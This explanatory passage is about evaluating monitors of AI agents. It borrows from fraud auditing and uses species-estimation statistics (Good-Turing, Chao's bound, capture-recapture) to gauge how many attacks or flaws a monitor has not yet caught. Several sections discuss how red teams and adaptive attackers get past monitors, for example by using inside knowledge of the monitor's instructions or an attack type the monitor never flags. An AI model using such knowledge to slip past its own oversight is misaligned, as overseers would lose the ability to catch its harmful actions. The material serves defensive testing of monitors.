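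The quality of a group discussion matters too. *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* found in an experiment that teams came up with fewer ideas overall than their members had produced separately, but more good ones. *Auditors’ Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud*, a survey covering 179 real audits, found that the quality of these discussions varied considerably. Joe Brazel, who co-wrote it, told NC State (2010) that teams with better discussions used techniques such as surprise inventory checks. Those teams may have been better at auditing anyway, so the survey can't show that the discussions led them to use those techniques.

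ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, also requires auditors to be somewhat unpredictable by varying what they check, when they check it and how much. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board announced a revised version in July 2025, and its *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) gives an effective date of 15 December 2026. According to Ciferi's *Side-by-side comparison*, the old version gave little guidance on what counts as unpredictable, and the revised version is more specific. It is too early to know whether auditors will respond with checks that clients don't expect or with slightly different samples of the usual documents.

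The University of Alabama's *Auditors Can Prevent Fraud Just by Tipping Their Hand* describes an experiment in which managers committed less fraud when they learned that auditors would think about how managers might evade detection. Those who committed fraud anyway worked harder to hide it. A company that announces its monitor may likewise see fewer attacks but detect a smaller share of them.

### Keeping some attacks away from the designers

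Designers of an AI monitor can test it on unfamiliar attacks by holding out one family of similar attacks at a time, as Kus and colleagues did with industrial detectors. The designers should keep that family out of the monitor's training data, its instructions, and the data used to set its threshold.

The designers should report results for each attack family separately, because an average can hide a family that the monitor nearly always misses. If two families share a trick, holding out only one of them leaves that trick in the training data.

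Holding out a family of attacks is harder when the monitor is a general-purpose language model, because its designers can't remove attacks already described in its training data. They can only keep those attacks out of its instructions and examples. For a stricter test, a separate team could invent new families after the monitor is finished and keep them secret until the test. Once the designers have seen the results and fixed the monitor, those families are no longer unlisted, and the next test needs different ones.

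The attacks in a held-out family are also fixed, whereas a real attacker can adjust. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of agent detectors, and only one included attackers who adapted to the detector. Red teams, people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, have often got past monitors that did well on fixed tests.

A realistic test gives at least some of these people inside knowledge, such as the monitor's instructions, its categories and its verdict on each attempt, because real attackers may learn these things by probing the monitor or from an employee. But testers who read the designers' list of attacks may start to think like the designers, so it makes sense for other testers to know only what the agent does and what outcome would count as harm, like the newcomers Dewar invites to read a plan.

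Companies can also measure how long it takes to find an attack that the monitor misses. Suppose five testers work separately for up to 40 hours each. Four succeed, after 3, 5, 8 and 20 hours, and the fifth doesn't. Together they spent 76 hours on four discoveries, or 19 hours per discovery. Leaving out the unsuccessful tester would give a misleading average of 9 hours.

This figure is often more useful than a detection rate because it measures how much effort an attack requires. After fixing the weaknesses, the company can repeat the test with new people. If they still need about 19 hours, the fixes have probably blocked particular attacks without making the monitor much harder to beat. The figure applies only to people with similar skills and tools. An attacker who can automate the search may need far less time.

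### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians have ways to estimate how much a search has missed, and ecologists use many of them to count species. Suppose the company has recorded 400 incidents involving its agents and sorted them into types. Six types have occurred exactly once, three have occurred twice, and the rest have occurred more often.

The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the Second World War. If n is the number of incidents and f_1 is the number of types seen once, the estimate is:

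f_1 / n = 6 / 400 = 1.5%

This works because each incident can be treated as the new one and compared with the other 399. Exactly six of the 400 incidents are of a type that doesn't appear among the others. With only six such incidents, the estimate is rough, and the true chance could easily be half or twice as large.

A 1.5% chance could come from one unseen type or from a hundred extremely rare ones. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a formula for the smallest number of unseen types that would fit the data. If f_2 is the number of types seen twice, then the number of unseen types, f_0, is at least:

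f_1² / (2f_2) = 6² / (2 × 3) = 6

To derive Chao's formula, suppose incidents of each type occur at random, averaging λ in a period of this length. The chances of seeing that type zero times, once and twice are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding each of these up over all types gives the expected values of f_0, f_1 and f_2. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then shows that the square of the expected f_1 is no more than twice the expected f_0 times the expected f_2. Rearranging this gives the formula. The two sides are equal only if every type is equally common. Otherwise, the expected number of unseen types is higher than the formula gives.

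With so few rare types, a single incident can change the lower bound a lot. If the next incident repeats one of the six types seen once, the bound falls from 6 to about 3. If it repeats one of the three types seen twice, the bound rises to 9. The bound also depends on how staff sort incidents. Staff who separate "paid the wrong supplier" from "paid the wrong amount" will tend to have more types with a single case than staff who call both "payment error".

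Another method compares two teams that search the same system independently. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a monitor, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 15 imply a total of 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. The calculation assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. But some flaws are easy to find and both teams will find them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the monitor also had 40 flaws that neither team could find, because both had the same training and read the same documents, the estimated total would still be 30.

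Software testers already use such estimates. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied them to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. He treated each input as an animal caught in a survey and each new program behaviour as a new species. A tester can then estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour, and use this to decide whether to continue.

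### Why an attacker breaks the estimates

These estimates assume that future cases will resemble past ones, which can be false even without an attacker. Many fuzzing tools, for example, adapt as they run by making variations on inputs that revealed something new. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme and two colleagues showed that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for such tools, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the tool adapts.

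The 1.5% estimate applies to an incident that arises in the same way as the previous 400. But an attacker who knows a type of attack missing from the record can use it every time, so the chance that their next attack is of an unseen type is close to 100%. Chao's formula has a similar limitation, since an attacker needs only one unseen type even if the formula correctly implies that at least six remain.

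The record may also be incomplete. If the 400 incidents are ones that the monitor flagged, a type that it never flags won't appear, however long the company waits. Such a type adds nothing to f_1 or f_2, so it doesn't affect either estimate. The company would do better to count incidents found through random inspection, bank records or outside complaints, although an inspector who doesn't recognise a type will leave it out too.

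The estimates are more reliable for accidents. An agent that makes mistakes while doing similar work each month isn't choosing them to avoid the monitor. The company can therefore reasonably expect one or two new types in the next 100 incidents and plan staff time to investigate them. The company should start counting again when it upgrades the model, since the new one may make different mistakes.

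In security tests, a high estimate of the remaining flaws is more informative than a low one. If testers are still finding many types of flaw only once, the company has good reason to keep testing. If they have stopped finding anything new, either few flaws remain or this team has run out of ideas. A second team with a different background can help show which. If the two teams' findings hardly overlap, the monitor probably has many more flaws, and the company should delay relying on it.
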